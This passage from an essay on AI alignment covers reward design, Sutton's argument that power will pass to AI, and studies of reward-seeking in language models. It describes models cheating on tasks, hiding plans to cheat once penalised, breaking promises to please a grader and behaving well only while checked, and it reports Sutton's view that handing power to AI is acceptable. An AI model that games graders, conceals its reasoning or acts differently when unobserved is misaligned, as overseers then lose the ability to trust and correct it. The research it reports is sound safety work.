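Feedback can change the weights w, but the reward always has this form. With some weights, a very powerful agent might get the most reward by forcing the user to exercise. If every other choice of weights has an equally bad flaw, a better way of choosing weights doesn't help.

Byrnes argues from examples that assume an agent far more capable than any that has learned without human data, so he has not proved that every setting is dangerous. But people who propose to build such an agent should be able to name a safe reward, and Silver and Sutton only sketch one. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that companies will have to solve the problem anyway, because a system that cheats is not much use. That is plausible for cheating that users notice, but not for an agent that behaves well only while someone is checking.

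Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists because, on his account, people also learn from reward, and many are kind. He is looking for it in human social instincts, which seem to make other people's approval and welfare rewarding in themselves. Nobody yet understands these instincts well enough to copy them. This is a reason to study the human mind even if doing so never makes AI more capable.

### Sutton on succession

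Sutton expects people to lose their dominant position whatever they do. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he gave a four-step argument that power will pass to AI systems, or to people enhanced by AI:

1. Humanity has no unified government and no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

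He encourages people to feel positive about this. He argues that living things reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas designers will understand the minds they build and be able to change them. He considers this change as important as the formation of stars and the beginning of life, and says people can choose to regard AI systems as their offspring. He accepts that some outcomes would be bad and wants change to be voluntary. But he thinks that humanity's record is poor and that insisting the future go one's own way is "kind of aggressive".

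Patel accepted all four steps but was not reassured. He said that future Nazis would be human too, and people would still be right to worry about giving them power. Similarly, he thought a Russian who was tired of the tsar should have asked what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. He suggested treating AI systems as parents treat children, trying to make them honest and unwilling to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values. Patel doubted it, but pointed out that parents give their children a good education anyway.

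The argument is also weaker than Sutton's word "inevitable" suggests. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government, although those chemicals were worth far less than AI. On the fourth step, Byrnes observes that working adults could take everything their frail parents own but mostly don't want to. European settlers in the Americas, however, often did take what other people had. The outcome depends heavily on what the more powerful side cares about, so even if succession is coming, people have good reason to influence the values of whatever succeeds them.

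Sutton's optimism about design is hard to reconcile with his own research programme. He wants designers to supply only a method of learning, and he calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex. Someone could understand every line of the method and still not know what a particular agent had come to value. He also warned that an agent that sends out copies to learn, then merges their knowledge into its own mind, could take in hidden goals too.

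### Starting from human text

A model trained on human text has concepts such as honesty, promises and harm before anyone gives it a goal. It also tends to act on them, because pretraining turns what people write directly into what the model writes. Byrnes contrasts this with an agent that has only a reward, which can watch someone queue for ice cream and learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but not that it ought to wait its turn. He therefore treats the apparent kindness of today's chatbots as some evidence that they really are kind, though he expects this to become less true as reinforcement learning contributes more to training.

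Language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can often read a plan before the model carries it out. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought. If they are right, developers may have to choose between a more efficient system and one whose plans they can read.

Human text also contains fraud, cruelty and stories about murderous robots. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code. One explanation is that the model already had a concept of a malicious person, and the training led it to act like one.

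Readable reasoning is fragile too. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about its plans to do so.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please their graders

The burning boat exploited its reward without any concept of reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes such reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score well and does that. A reward-seeker may write honest code only because it expects a grader to catch cheating. It will look trustworthy in tests, then behave differently once it concludes that nobody is grading its work or that the grader is easy to fool.

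Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two motives apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training, and tested each like this:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the program that grades the model rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty.
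2. They wrote a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set, so that it would treat the contents as fact.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

If a model follows its developers, it should break the promise more often after reading that the leaders want the task finished. Both versions of o3 did the opposite, and the later one did so far more strongly:

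| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Learning that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. The documents made the late version honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. They did not make it more dishonest than before, since it already broke the promise about 87 percent of the time.

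The researchers found a similar trend in choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the versions sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. Comparisons that left out the grader, such as users against leaders, changed little. When the researchers deliberately trained models to please one party, the method correctly identified which one. They also examined versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that other people had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

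The results from Højmark and colleagues also show the limits of reading a model's reasoning. On the tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at graders in 39 to 42 percent, so they sometimes took such actions without mentioning the grader. The researchers cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader without saying so in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes.

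This is strong evidence about one training run, but the result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result.

All these models were language models trained on human text before reinforcement learning, so the results don't directly show how an agent trained only by experience would behave. Such an agent would not have read about graders, so it would have to discover for itself that one existed.

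### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training may be one such pressure. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

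Suppose a model has 1,000 successful attempts during training. If they all come from one task, training can reinforce a trick that works only on that task 1,000 times. If they come from 100 different tasks, each task's trick is reinforced about ten times, but reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, could still be reinforced 1,000 times. This assumes that what the model learns on one task carries over to the others. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

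A trait can also spread without earning any reward. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60 percent of its correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Training that makes correct answers more likely will also make flattery more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulation, where a trait became more or less common depending on whether it tended to accompany the rewarded quality. The trait could not spread if no available action displayed it.

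The starting point therefore matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how fast training changes a behaviour:

change per batch = k × π × A

Here π is how often the model already shows the behaviour, A is its average advantage in reward, and k is a constant for the training method. If two behaviours have the same advantage, one that appears in 20 percent of answers will at first change 100 times as fast as one that appears in 0.2 percent. The Beam researchers fitted k on a single run, and their predicted gains in reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The same approach predicted whether training would amplify or suppress a particular kind of misbehaviour.

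These findings support a modest version of the safety case for training on human text. Pretraining can make good behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to build on, but it can't protect that behaviour from a reward that favours something else. The findings also raise a concern about the agents Silver and Sutton propose, which would meet more varied situations than any current model and learn from reward for as long as they run.

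### Whether human-like systems are easier to predict

People have to guess where a system will fail before they can use it safely. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses. A participant saw a language model answer one question, then judged whether it would get another right. People generalised much as they would about a person, expecting success on a hard problem to mean success on an easier one, but language models often solve the harder problem and fail the easier one. In high-stakes settings, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to trust them with, because the larger models' successes made people overconfident.

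A system that organised concepts as people do might make less surprising mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained vision models on human judgments of similarity, and the models tended to be uncertain about the same comparisons that people took a long time to decide. This gives the idea some support, but the study did not test whether users could predict the models' mistakes.

Cooperative games provide a more practical test. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues at Berkeley used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but badly with people, because they relied on their partner playing as they did. Agents trained with an imitation of human players did much better with people. Two years later, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent with a varied group of artificial partners,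 including unskilled ones, and no human data. In this game, at least, it worked better with people than an agent trained on human play, and people preferred it as a partner.
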